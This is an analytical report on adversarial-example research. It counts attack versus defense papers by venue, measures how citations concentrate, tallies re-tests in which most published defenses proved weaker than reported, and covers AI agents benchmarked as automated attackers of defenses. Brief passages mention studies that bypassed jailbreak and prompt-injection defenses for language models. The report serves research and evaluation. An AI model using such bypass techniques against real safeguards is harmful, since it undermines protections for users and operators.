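Counting every relevant paper at a conference avoids relying on which papers an overview chose to cite. The survey by Akhtar and colleagues found more than 400 such papers. About 74 percent of those at machine learning venues dealt with defenses, compared with 40 percent at vision venues. If all the other papers were about attacks, there would be 0.35 attack papers per defense paper at machine learning venues and 1.5 at vision venues. Some of the others were probably theoretical studies, so the true ratios may be lower.

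Both these figures and Zhang's show more defenses than attacks at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and more attacks than defenses at vision conferences. The figures differ in size partly because Zhang includes privacy attacks and counts only papers cited in 16 overviews. The survey also describes defense papers more loosely at machine learning venues, where 74 percent of papers were "dealing with" defenses, than at vision venues, where 40 percent made defense their central topic. A paper that proposes an attack and also tests a countermeasure might meet the first description but not the second.

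Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers at the four security conferences, of which 64 were attack papers and 24 were defense papers, a ratio of 2.7. The ratio for a single year can be misleading. There were 7 defense papers in 2019, 3 in 2020 and 14 in 2021, and the ratios for those years were 2.3, 7.0 and 1.9.

Their table lists individual papers, so evasion can also be counted separately from poisoning, model theft and membership inference. Evasion accounts for 34 of the attack papers and 12 of the defense papers, or 2.8 to 1. However, six of those 34 mainly propose a system for something else, such as detecting malware or phishing, and also test it against evasion. Under the definition of an attack paper used here, those six count as neither attack nor defense papers. Without them, the ratio is 28 to 12, or 2.3 to 1.

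This is stronger evidence about security conferences than Zhang's because it does not depend on citations. The two results are close despite coming from different methods, so it is fairly safe to conclude that security conferences publish at least twice as many attack papers as defense papers.

A much larger collection, assembled for *AutoAdvExBench*, can't settle the ratio because the researchers counted only defenses. Carlini and four colleagues narrowed just over 10,000 arXiv papers to 1,652 that might describe a defense against adversarial examples. The remaining 8,350 or so include surveys, theory, work on other threats and papers that the first filter selected by mistake, so the collection is not evidence of five attacks for every defense.

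The figure of 1,652 is also only a rough count of defense papers on arXiv. The researchers used a language model to select the papers and accepted a fairly high rate of false positives to miss few defenses. Without a matching count of attack papers, the figure can't be used to calculate a ratio.

### Papers that attack and defend

All these counts depend on how the labeler classifies papers that contain both an attack and a defense. Suppose that out of 100 papers, 40 contain only an attack, 35 contain only a defense and 25 contain both.

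| Treatment of the 25 mixed papers | Attack | Defense | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as attacks | 65 | 35 | 1.86 |
| Leave them out | 40 | 35 | 1.14 |
| Count them on both sides | 65 | 60 | 1.08 |
| Count them as defenses | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |

Zhang's rule classifies each paper by its dominant contribution and leaves out papers without one. This is a reasonable compromise, but it still requires a judgment about each mixed paper, and some of the field's best-known papers are mixed.

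Adversarial training is the clearest example. In the form that Madry and colleagues made standard in 2017, it looks for network weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max J(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ no larger than ε ].

The inner maximization is an attack, which looks for the change δ that raises the error J the most. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Madry and colleagues carried out the inner step with projected gradient descent, a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method. Li, Xie and Li cite the Madry paper once as the source of a strong attack and again as that of a defense.

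Papers have combined attacks and defenses since the beginning of the deep learning phase. Researchers remember the 2013 paper by Szegedy's group for discovering adversarial examples, but it also proposed training on them, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which is an attack, and adversarial training with it in the same paper. Someone who had to label each paper as either attack or defense would probably call the first an attack paper and could justify either label for the second.

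Papers that break defenses to improve testing are hard to classify for a different reason. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses to show how researchers should design adaptive attacks. Their paper would most likely count as an attack paper, because Zhang's definition of an attack includes evaluating a method of exploitation, but its purpose was to help people build defenses that work. A paper that consists mainly of advice on testing, such as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, would probably go into the third group and be left out of the ratio.

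Counting papers makes attacks on defenses look rarer than they are, so the ratio of attack papers to defense papers is a poor guide to how often attackers succeed. *AutoAdvExBench* reports that researchers do not usually regard breaking one defense as enough for a paper, so published attacks tend to break many at once. It gives examples of papers that broke eight, nine, ten and thirteen defenses. The defenses broken in those four papers could account for as many as 40 defense papers.

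Some "defense" papers are about certification and may not defend anything. Let m(x′) be the network's score for the true label of a changed input x′, minus its highest score for any other label. The network classifies x′ correctly when m(x′) is positive. Attacks and verification methods both concern the smallest value of m(x′) within a distance ε of the original image. An attack that finds a changed image with a negative value proves that the network is vulnerable near the original. A verification method that proves the smallest value is positive shows that no such image exists within that distance.

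Zhang's rule counts a paper on a better attack as an attack paper and a paper on a better verification method as a defense paper, although verification alone does not make a network harder to fool. Li, Xie and Li describe attacks and verification as "approaching from two sides" the same goal of measuring robustness precisely. For example, if an attack fools a network on 40 of 100 images that it originally classified correctly, and a verification method certifies 45 of the others, the network is robust on at least 45 of the images and at most 60. Many of the 162 defense papers in the certified-robustness overview are about verification. Zhang's overall ratio would be higher if these were counted separately, as measurement papers.

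Tools that protect people by attacking a model are also hard to classify. One of the 16 overviews covers tools for avoiding facial recognition, which Zhang labeled as attacks because they are designed to defeat a recognition system. That overview has 48 attack papers and 13 defense papers. If the 48 counted as defenses instead, the ratio of attack to defense citations across all 16 overviews would fall from 1.40 to 1.21.

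The context of a citation can also affect whether a reader labels a paper as attack or defense research. Suya and colleagues cite several studies of adversarially trained networks because an attacker can use such a network to create images that fool other models. Someone who saw those studies only in their black-box overview might label them as attack research. In an overview of training methods, the same studies would look more like defense research or fit neither label.

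### Adversarial examples alone

Zhang's data include too few overviews of adversarial examples to show whether attack papers outnumber defense papers in that field. Judging by their titles, only three of the 16 overviews are mainly about evasion: the ones on black-box attacks, certified robustness and speech recognition. Together they cite 230 attack papers and 187 defense papers, again about 1.23 to 1. But that ratio mostly reflects the 172 attack papers in the black-box overview and the 162 defense papers in the certified robustness overview. Replacing the black-box overview with a second one on certified robustness would have put defense papers far ahead.

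The additional surveys give little evidence on whether attack papers outnumber defense papers. Zhang lists five on adversarial examples, and three have counts for both, totaling 108 attack papers and 83 defense papers. Two of those three cover physical attacks, such as printed patterns that hide a person from a camera. The only general one, by Serban, Poll and Visser, covers object recognition and cites 27 attacks and 45 defenses.

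The conference counts are a better basis for an estimate. The estimate below assumes that Akhtar and colleagues found exactly 400 papers, half at machine learning venues and half at vision venues, and that every paper not about defense was about attacks. It also includes the evasion papers from the security conferences.

| Venues | Years | Attack | Defense | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | about 2018–2020 | 52 | 148 | 0.35 |
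| Computer vision | about 2018–2020 | 120 | 80 | 1.5 |
| Security | 2019–2021 | 34 | 12 | 2.8 |
| All three | | 206 | 240 | 0.86 |

In this estimate, defenses outnumber attacks even though two of the three groups published more attacks. The security conferences have the highest ratio of attacks to defenses but published only about a tenth of the papers. The result would hold even if the assumptions were somewhat wrong. Vision venues would have to account for about 63 percent of the 400 papers for attacks and defenses to be equal, and Akhtar and colleagues found that the two kinds of venue published at nearly the same rate.

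Attack papers on adversarial examples therefore probably did not outnumber defense papers at the leading conferences in those years. A researcher who mainly followed security conferences could easily have thought they did. Zhang attributes the attack majority to researchers' incentives, but for adversarial examples any such explanation would also have to account for the machine learning conferences, where about three in four papers were about defense.

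None of this shows the balance after 2021, or among the large majority of papers that never reached a leading conference. Labeling a random sample from Carlini's list would be a simple way to measure it. If the true ratio of attack to defense papers were 1.24, attacks would make up 55 percent of the two groups combined, and a sample of about 330 attack and defense papers would be enough to distinguish that from an even split with the usual 95 percent confidence. At least two people should label each paper, and mixed papers should be counted separately so that readers can see how much the result depends on them.

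## How citations concentrate on a few attack papers

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presents three attacks that find adversarial examples in neural networks. It is the most cited paper ever to appear at a leading security conference, with 11,403 citations on Google Scholar by June 2025. The best-known attack papers from security conferences have more citations than the best-known defense papers, although the size of the gap depends heavily on this one paper. Citations across the field seem to be about as concentrated as in machine learning generally.

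### Counts for the best-known papers

Konrad Rieck's group in Berlin collected the counts below from Google Scholar between May and July 2025 for MLSEC's *Security Papers from the 2010s*. The table includes the nine papers on adversarial examples among the ten most cited security papers of their year. To adjust for age, the last column divides each paper's citations by the average for security papers from the same year.

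| Paper | Type | Citations | Multiple of the year's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner (2017) | attack | 11,403 | 73 |
| *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2016) | attack | 5,452 | 31 |
| *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017) | attack | 4,725 | 30 |
| *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations* (2016) | defense | 4,206 | 24 |
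| *Feature Squeezing* (2018) | defense | 2,403 | 18 |
| *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016) | attack | 2,116 | 12 |
| *MagNet* (2017) | defense | 1,556 | 10 |
| *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2019) | defense | 1,224 | 11 |
| *TextBugger* (2019) | attack | 917 | 9 |

Nicolas Papernot is the first author of the second, third and fourth papers, which present two of the three most cited attacks and the most cited defense.

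The ranking covers only security conferences, so it leaves out four of the field's standard references. The papers by Szegedy's and Goodfellow's groups appeared at ICLR, as did Madry and colleagues' *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The fourth, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2016), presents an attack and appeared at the vision conference CVPR. It came 11th in Paper Digest's automated ranking of that year's CVPR papers, *Most Influential CVPR 2016 Paper* (2026).

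Adding these four to the table would require Google Scholar counts from about the same date. Counts from another database would not be comparable, because Google Scholar usually counts more citations than databases such as Semantic Scholar, partly by including theses and reports. Large studies often use Semantic Scholar because Google Scholar has no official interface for downloading data. According to MLSEC's *Influential Security Papers*, Rieck's group stopped updating its ranking in September 2025, after Google began blocking automated access.

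Carlini and Wagner's attack paper rose to the top of the citation ranking for computer security papers within a few years. In June 2018 a cryptography paper from 1993 ranked first, according to Boing Boing's *Ranking the most influential computer security papers ever published* (2018). By August 2022 the attack paper was the sixth most cited ever to appear at a security conference, according to Carlini's *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (2022). By autumn 2024 it ranked first in MLSEC's *Top-100 Security Papers*, with 9,843 citations. It gained another 1,560 by June 2025, nearly six a day. At that pace it would have about 14,500 by the end of 2026.

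### Measuring concentration

One measure of concentration is the share of all citations that goes to the top 1 or 10 percent of papers. Another is the gap between the mean and median number of citations per paper. A few very highly cited papers raise the mean but hardly affect the median, so a large gap is a sign of concentration.

The Gini coefficient takes every paper into account. It is 0 if all papers have the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single paper has them all. For n papers in order from the least cited (c₁) to the most cited (cₙ), it is

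G = Σ (2i − n − 1) cᵢ / (n × Σ cᵢ).

For the nine papers in the table, the weights (2i − n − 1) run from −8 for *TextBugger* to +8 for Carlini and Wagner. The weighted sum is 126,112 and the papers have 34,002 citations in total, so

G = 126,112 / (9 × 34,002) ≈ 0.41.

The nine papers have a mean of 3,778 citations and a median of 2,403, and the top paper has 34 percent of their combined citations. These figures understate concentration in the field because all nine papers are heavily cited, and a full sample would add thousands of papers with few or no citations.

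ETO's data on adversarial machine learning cover many more papers. For nine countries, ETO gives the number of articles and the average citations per article, both for all articles from 2019 to 2024 and for what seems to be the most cited tenth. Multiplying the number of articles by the average gives each group's total citations.

| Group | Articles | Citations | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|
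| Most cited group | 3,025 | about 483,000 | 160 |
| All other articles | 21,632 | about 250,000 | 12 |
| Total | 24,657 | about 733,000 | 30 |

About 12 percent of the articles have 66 percent of the citations. That share of citations ranges from 47 percent for India to 74 percent for the United States and Singapore. Articles with authors in two of the nine countries count twice, which would slightly inflate the 66 percent if such articles are more often in that 12 percent.

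These totals set a minimum for the Gini coefficient, even without data on individual articles. If every article within each group had the same number of citations, the coefficient would be the difference between the two percentages, 0.66 − 0.12 = 0.54. The true value must be higher because citations also vary within each group.

Citation counts often come close to a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the counts form a bell curve. If these counts do too, a lognormal fit to the table gives a rough estimate of the true Gini coefficient, about 0.73, and a median of about 9 citations. The top 1 percent of articles would have between a fifth and a quarter of all citations.

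These results cover adversarial machine learning in general and start in 2019, so they leave out all the founding papers and most of those in the first table.

### What is normal in machine learning

A Gini coefficient of 0.73 is ordinary for AI research. In *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied 60,406 papers from seven AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, and the coefficient for each conference and year was consistently between 0.6 and 0.8. The estimate for adversarial machine learning combines six years of articles, so some of its inequality comes from differences in the articles' ages. The coefficient for a single year would probably be a little lower.

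Comparing mean and median citations per paper gives a similar result. At ICLR, papers averaged 230 citations, 6.6 times the median of 35. At ACL, a language-processing conference, the mean was 98 and the median was 32, a ratio of 3.1. The estimated ratio for adversarial machine learning is about 3.4.

A low Gini coefficient can reflect uniformly few citations rather than attention spread widely over good work. Ma and colleagues gave this explanation for IJCAI, a general AI conference, where they found the lowest coefficients. At most of the conferences, citations were least concentrated around 2019 to 2021 and then became more concentrated again, so they found no steady rise in inequality over the decade.

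Carlini and Wagner's citation count is exceptional for security research, however. Their paper has 73 times the average for its year, while the most cited security paper in each of the other years from 2013 to 2019 had between 11 and 47 times the average. If Rieck's group counted about 700 papers from 2017, this one paper would have about a tenth of that year's citations. Its count is probably so high partly because machine learning researchers, who far outnumber security researchers, also cite it. It has about 50 times as many citations as the average ICLR paper, although that comparison mixes counts from Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar.

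After adjustment for age, a newer paper has overtaken Carlini and Wagner's. MLSEC's *Normalized Top-100 Security Papers* ranks a 2024 study of the jailbreak prompts that people share online first, Carlini and Wagner's paper second, and a 2024 paper on generating jailbreaks automatically third. The top-ranked study had only 699 citations in July 2025, but the average security paper from 2024 had fewer than eight. When the average is that low, a year or two of intense interest in a subject can push a paper's citations many times higher.

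### Attacks as measuring instruments

Researchers use standard attacks to measure a network's robustness, so a paper that proposes a defense often cites the attacks it ran. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented DeepFool as a way to compute a classifier's robustness. Carlini and Wagner hoped that researchers would use their attacks as a benchmark for future defenses. By 2018, testing a new defense against such attacks had become standard practice.

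Testing new defenses against the same few attacks can direct most citations to attacks, even in a field with more defenses. Suppose 100 new defense papers each test against the same four attacks and compare their results with three of 30 earlier defenses. Each attack receives 100 citations, while each earlier defense receives an average of 10. Together, the four attacks receive 57 percent of these citations.

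Carlini gives several reasons why researchers chose this attack as a benchmark. Earlier attacks often used elaborate rules for picking which pixels to change, which made them hard to adapt to a network with a defense. The new attack used gradient descent, the method used to train networks, and worked with all the common measures of distance between two images. The paper also compared it thoroughly with previous attacks and specified details that others had left unclear, such as whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or 0 to 255.

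Defense papers alone probably cannot account for Carlini and Wagner's 11,403 citations. *AutoAdvExBench* identified 1,652 arXiv papers as possible defenses. If all of them cited Carlini and Wagner, they would supply only 14 percent of the total. Unless there are several times as many defense papers outside arXiv, most of the citations must come from other work, such as new attacks, surveys, and papers that mention adversarial examples only in passing.

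Researchers also cite Carlini's attack when they don't need the best available tool. Carlini describes it as slow and too complicated, with 10,000 steps of gradient descent and 20 rounds of tuning. He considers the later projected gradient descent (PGD) attack of Madry and colleagues simpler and better, and says it rightly became the method of choice. Citations of Carlini's older paper still rose by 16 percent between September 2024 and June 2025.

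### Libraries, early starts and copied references

Software libraries help make certain attacks standard. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes several of these libraries, including IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which supplies ready-made attacks and defenses. With such a library, a researcher can run a well-known attack with little extra work, while a less common one might need new code. Results are also easier to compare when many papers use the same attacks, which gives researchers another reason to use them.

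Libraries can also shift citations to a different paper while leaving them just as concentrated. AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no manual tuning, and a public leaderboard called RobustBench uses it to rank defenses. A researcher who runs AutoAttack may cite the paper that introduced it and skip the older work its parts are based on.

Early papers may also benefit from cumulative advantage, which means that papers with many citations gain new ones more easily because more people come across them. In the simplest version, every paper gains citations in proportion to the number it already has. All counts then grow by the same percentage and the gaps between papers widen. The counts from Rieck's group come fairly close to this:

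| Paper | Autumn 2024 | Mid-2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 9,843 | 11,403 | 16% |
| *Feature Squeezing* | 2,067 | 2,403 | 16% |
| *Practical Black-Box Attacks* | 4,175 | 4,725 | 13% |
| Defensive distillation | 3,786 | 4,206 | 11% |
| *The Limitations of Deep Learning* | 4,924 | 5,452 | 11% |
| *Accessorize to a Crime* | 1,913 | 2,116 | 11% |

However, similar percentage growth is weak evidence for cumulative advantage. Papers of the same age would also grow by equal percentages if each gained citations at its own constant rate, because that rate would determine both the old total and the new gain. The subject of a paper also matters. Citations to *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, a 2016 paper on protecting training data, grew by 24 percent over a similar period.

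Carlini attributes most of the paper's success to luck and says that someone else would have done the work just as well. In 2016 little was known about adversarial examples, so simple ideas were still available, and deep learning had just become fashionable. Reviewers for the conference Euro S&P rejected the paper, and one comment was that it had "limited novelty". If Carlini is right, researchers needed a standard attack and would have concentrated their citations on one paper anyway.

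Authors also tend to repeat references from earlier introductions. Talluri's review of related work, published more than a decade after the first papers on deep networks, opens with the fast gradient sign method, then covers Carlini and Wagner's attack on defensive distillation and Madry and colleagues' adversarial training. These works are relevant, but citing them is weak evidence that the new paper used their methods. One review cannot show how common the habit is. A researcher could test this by comparing how often recent papers cite the founding works only in the introduction with how often they cite them in the experiments.

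### Whether attacks really have most of the citations

In the nine-paper sample, the five attack papers have 24,613 citations, or 72 percent of the total, and the four defense papers have 9,389. Expressing citations as multiples of each year's average gives attack papers 71 percent, so the age of the papers does not explain the difference.

One paper, Carlini and Wagner, has a large effect on this result. Without it, attacks would have 58 percent of the citations, averaging about 3,300 per paper compared with about 2,350 for defenses. With four papers left on each side, that lead could easily be due to chance.

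Such a lead is also most likely to appear at security conferences, because they publish at least twice as many attack papers as defense papers. Defenses are more common at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The paper by Goodfellow and colleagues and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Madry and colleagues, two of the standard references from ICLR, each combine an attack with a defense.

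Attacks lead defenses by 15,224 citations in the sample, but adding Madry and colleagues' paper, which presents both an attack and a defense, could reverse that result. If we labeled it a defense and it had more than 15,224 citations, defenses would lead. If we labeled it an attack, the attack lead would grow by the paper's full citation count. Splitting its citations equally would leave the lead unchanged, but we shouldn't assume that half the citing papers used the attack and half the defense. It would be better to read a random sample of the citing papers and record what each one used.

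The overviews in Zhang's collection overlapped more on attacks than on defenses, which supports the same conclusion as the nine-paper sample. We would expect this if researchers share a few standard attacks but disagree about which defenses are important. However, the collection covers AI security in general, so it is only indirect evidence about adversarial examples.

The most cited papers supplied methods that later researchers could reuse, and most of those methods were attacks. The main exception is adversarial training, a defense that many later defenses build on or are compared with.

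### Citations to broken defenses

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations* is the most cited defense paper in the sample. Papernot and colleagues presented it at IEEE S&P in 2016. Defensive distillation trains a network on the probabilities that another network assigns to each label, which makes its output change less when the input changes slightly. In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner reported that they had broken the defense.

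Most of the paper's 4,206 citations must therefore date from after the defense failed. The paper gained 420 of them between October 2024 and July 2025, more than one a day. It also stayed almost as far above the average for 2016 security papers, going from 2,314 percent to 2,311 percent.

A citation count includes criticism as well as approval. Talluri, for example, cites defensive distillation only to note that stronger attacks defeated it. Other authors may use it as a baseline, mention it as history, or cite it without knowing that it failed. Carlini and Wagner's well-known attack probably brings the defense extra citations, because anyone who describes the attack is likely to cite the method it broke.

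The 2019 paper on certified robustness had 11 times its year's average citations, compared with 24 times for defensive distillation. It certifies predictions using random noise and a mathematical argument from data privacy, so a stronger attack cannot break the guarantee in the same way. Later work on certification may instead cite randomized smoothing, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues, so the lower count does not show that researchers prefer defenses that fail.

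Carlini calls citations "a terrible metric of impact". As evidence, he notes that his paper has more citations than the papers that introduced differential and linear cryptanalysis, two basic techniques for breaking ciphers. He considers that work about 100 times more important than his own.

Reading the sentences that cite a defense would show why authors cite it. A researcher could take a random sample of 200 papers that cite defensive distillation and estimate the share that describe it as broken to within about 7 percentage points. If that share were large, most of the citations would be acknowledging the attack that broke it. If many authors still presented it as a working defense, the citation count would instead show how slowly researchers learn that a defense has failed.

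## How many published defenses survived re-testing

A count of defense papers includes every defense that later failed. In four well-known re-tests, researchers attacked 41 published defenses and found at least 39 weaker than reported. These 41 are a small, non-random sample of the literature, so the failure rate for all defenses could be quite different.

### The main re-tests

In a re-test, researchers build an adaptive attack against an existing defense within the original paper's threat model. The four re-testing studies are *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues, and *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022).

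| Re-test | Selection | Defenses | Weaker than reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples | 10 | 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | ICLR 2018 papers claiming, without a proof, to resist an attacker with full knowledge | 9 | 7 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, one for each idea | 13 | 13 |
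| Croce and colleagues, 2022 | recent defenses that run an optimization on each input | 9 | 9 |

The 2017 study examined ten detectors, which try to recognize adversarial examples and reject them. One detector caught 98.5 percent of the altered images of digits from an attacker who didn't know about it. An attacker who did know evaded it every time, with changes only about 10 percent larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

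Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defenses from ICLR 2018, seven of which relied on hiding the gradients that attacks follow. Once the researchers worked around this, six of the seven, used on their own, classified between 0 and 9 percent of altered images correctly. The seventh classified 55 percent correctly. The other two defenses used adversarial training. Madry and colleagues' version scored 47 percent, and the re-test did not contradict its claims. A variant scored 15 percent against changes half as large, so it survived only weakly. That variant may be why *AutoAdvExBench* credits the study with breaking eight defenses instead of seven.

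Authors then began to test their defenses more thoroughly. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses that their own authors had tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Known techniques still broke all thirteen defenses in the 2020 study. Often the original authors had reused an attack designed for an older defense without adapting it to their own. Twelve of the thirteen teams accepted that the new attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

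The 2022 study gives the clearest comparison of reported and re-tested results. The table shows the percentage of altered images that each defense classified correctly, and the last column shows the percentage for the same network without the defense. The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs of ten kinds of object.

| Where the defense appeared | Reported | Re-tested | Without the defense |
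|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| ICLR (smaller changes) | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Preprint | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| AAAI | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| ICLR | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Preprint | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| ICML workshop | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| ICCV | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| ICML | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

Average accuracy fell from 60 percent to 38 percent on re-testing, only 4 points above the average without the defenses. Nearly all of that gain comes from the ICML defense in the last row. The other eight improved accuracy by half a point on average, and four of the nine made the network easier to fool. The nine defenses also increased the computation needed to classify an image by a factor of 2 to 518.

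Counting failures also leaves out how large they were. In the table, the ICCV defense lost 5 points and the second ICLR defense lost 47, but each counts as one failure.

Even a standard attack can reveal inflated results. In 2020 Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 models with AutoAttack, RobustBench's standard set of attacks. Talluri reports that accuracy was lower than originally claimed in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. Re-tests of language model defenses have had similar results. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one study that bypassed 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and another that bypassed all eight defenses it tested.

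### The selection problem

Tramèr's group chose thirteen defenses for variety and broke them all. When two defenses shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, the group tested only one. Because the sample wasn't random, we can't use the result to conclude with 95 percent confidence that at least 79 percent of all defenses would fail. A random sample would have supported that conclusion (0.79 to the power of 13 is about 0.05).

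Re-testing only one defense per idea can greatly exaggerate the failure rate. Suppose that 60 of 100 defense papers are variants of one method that works, and the other 40 each propose a different method that fails. A re-tester who takes one paper per idea tests 41 defenses and breaks 40 of them, or 98 percent, although only 40 percent of the papers propose a defense that fails. Adversarial training, the method that has held up best, has dozens of variants.

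The ICLR 2018 study comes closest to covering a whole population because it included every accepted defense that met its criteria. But it left out two defenses with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed to resist only attackers who cannot see inside the model. If those three were sound, the failure rate at the conference was 7 in 12 (58 percent) rather than 7 in 9 (78 percent). Croce's group, by contrast, chose a type of defense that standard attacks are known to test poorly, so there was already reason to doubt the published results.

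Publication probably biases the failure rate further upward, because a researcher who breaks ten defenses can publish a paper, while one who confirms that a single defense works may have nothing to publish. But selection can also make the failure rate look too low, because most of the defenses in these studies had passed review at a leading conference, and the many that never did may be worse.

Few defenses have also been re-tested. The 41 defenses in the four re-tests are equal to only 2.5 percent of the 1,652 possible defense papers in *AutoAdvExBench*. The RobustBench leaderboard adds more independent tests. *RobustBench* (2020) reported more than 120 evaluations, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. Several models often come from the same paper, but even if each came from a different one, the leaderboard and the four re-tests together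 would cover only about 14 percent of the 1,652.

### From 612,495 papers to 46

*AutoAdvExBench* describes the most systematic attempt to collect testable defenses, a four-step selection meant to produce a varied set for testing AI agents.

| What remained | Papers | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Papers collected from arXiv | 612,495 | – |
| Possibly about adversarial examples | just over 10,000 | about 1.7% |
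| Possibly defenses | 1,652 | about 16% |
| Confirmed defenses with code, different from one another | 211 | 12.8% |
| Defenses whose code ran | 46 | 21.8% |

After two automated filtering steps, the researchers dropped papers without a link to public code and read the rest themselves. The first row is described as almost all arXiv papers from ten years, but arXiv received more than 100,000 papers a year for most of that time, so the collection was probably limited to computer science and related subjects.

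The 46 papers are 2.8 percent of the 1,652, but this is not the share of defenses that other researchers can reproduce. The step from 1,652 to 211 removed papers that were not defenses, had no public code, or were too similar to others. If 600 of the papers were defenses with public code, for example, the similarity filter would have removed 389 of them without anyone trying to run them.

The last step, from 211 to 46, is closer to a test of reproducibility, but the researchers spent only a few hours on each paper, and most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions. They stress that they are not claiming that these papers contain errors. The 22 percent is best read as the share of defenses an experienced outsider could get running quickly. More time, or help from the original authors, would presumably have raised it.

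Whether a defense's code runs doesn't show whether the defense works, but unusable code is a serious obstacle to re-testing. Four in five of these defenses would have needed code repairs before an attack could begin.

### AI agents as re-testers

The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, because some describe several defenses and some have more than one version of the code. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether an AI agent can break each implementation, and counts an attack as successful if accuracy on altered images falls below half the accuracy on unaltered ones. It also includes 24 defenses that Google had rewritten as teaching exercises, with short, tidy code.

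In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent on the real defenses used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51. Half of its 40 failures came at the first stage, when the agent had to get the defense to accept an image and return a prediction in a usable form. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from July, reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent of the real defenses and a combination of agents broke 37 percent. The same combination broke 87 percent of the exercises, so the code of the real defenses accounted for much of their difficulty.

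This benchmark seems to have no published scores for the models of late 2026. Talluri still cites the rates from early 2025, which are probably far too low for current agents because they depended so much on handling old and untidy software. *Claudini* (2026) reports that newer agents have written algorithms that outperform more than 30 existing methods of attacking language models.

In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defense needs its own approach. A later study that both men worked on showed that agents can partly automate these attacks. Unlike a fixed set of attacks, an agent can read a defense's code and adapt its attack to it.

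Cheap re-testing would let researchers avoid the selection problem by testing a random sample of defenses instead of the ones they found interesting or doubtful. In March 2025 the agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so attacking all 1,652 would have cost roughly $840 to $6,200, not counting the work of getting the code to run. Reviewers could also run an agent before accepting a paper. *Claudini* proposes such automated attacks as the minimum test for any new defense.

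Automated tests would still give only a lower bound on the failure rate. A successful attack shows that a defense is weak, but an attack may also fail because the agent is weak. If 80 percent of defenses were breakable and agents broke half of those, the measured failure rate would be 40 percent. Running the agents on defenses that experts have already broken would show how many they miss, although the published attacks may be in the agents' training data.

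### What lasted

Adversarial training has survived years of adaptive attacks, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that it works poorly on very large models, protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel found that adversarially trained networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

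Certified methods have also lasted, since they rest on proofs. However, the guarantees from randomized smoothing, the best-known method for large networks, usually don't cover all the changes too small for a person to notice. The software that checks such proofs can also have bugs. Talluri describes a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verification tools.

The RobustBench leaderboard lets readers compare progress on adversarial training with the number of papers. It exists because, after more than 3,000 papers, it was "still unclear which approaches really work", according to RobustBench. The table shows the best result to date on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, taken from the model list in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*. The paper totals are rough estimates, interpolated from the dated totals for Carlini's list and the 2021 survey.

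| End of year | Best accuracy on altered images | Papers on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.5% | 1,300 |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 2,500 |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 4,700 |
| 2022 | 66.6% | 7,100 |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 9,500 |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 12,000 |

The number of papers grew about ninefold in five years, while the best model's error rate fell by about a third, from 40 to 26 percent. Researchers posted about 4,600 papers in 2021 and 2022, when record accuracy rose by less than a percentage point, and about 4,900 in the next two years, when it rose by 7 points. The paper count is therefore a poor guide to progress on this problem. Most of these papers had other aims, so dividing papers by points would not measure the field's productivity.

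Part of the improvement also came from larger networks. For one design, WideResNet-28-10, the best result rose from 59.5 to 67.7 percent, which is about 8 of the 14 points. Some of those 8 points came from better training data, including artificial images.

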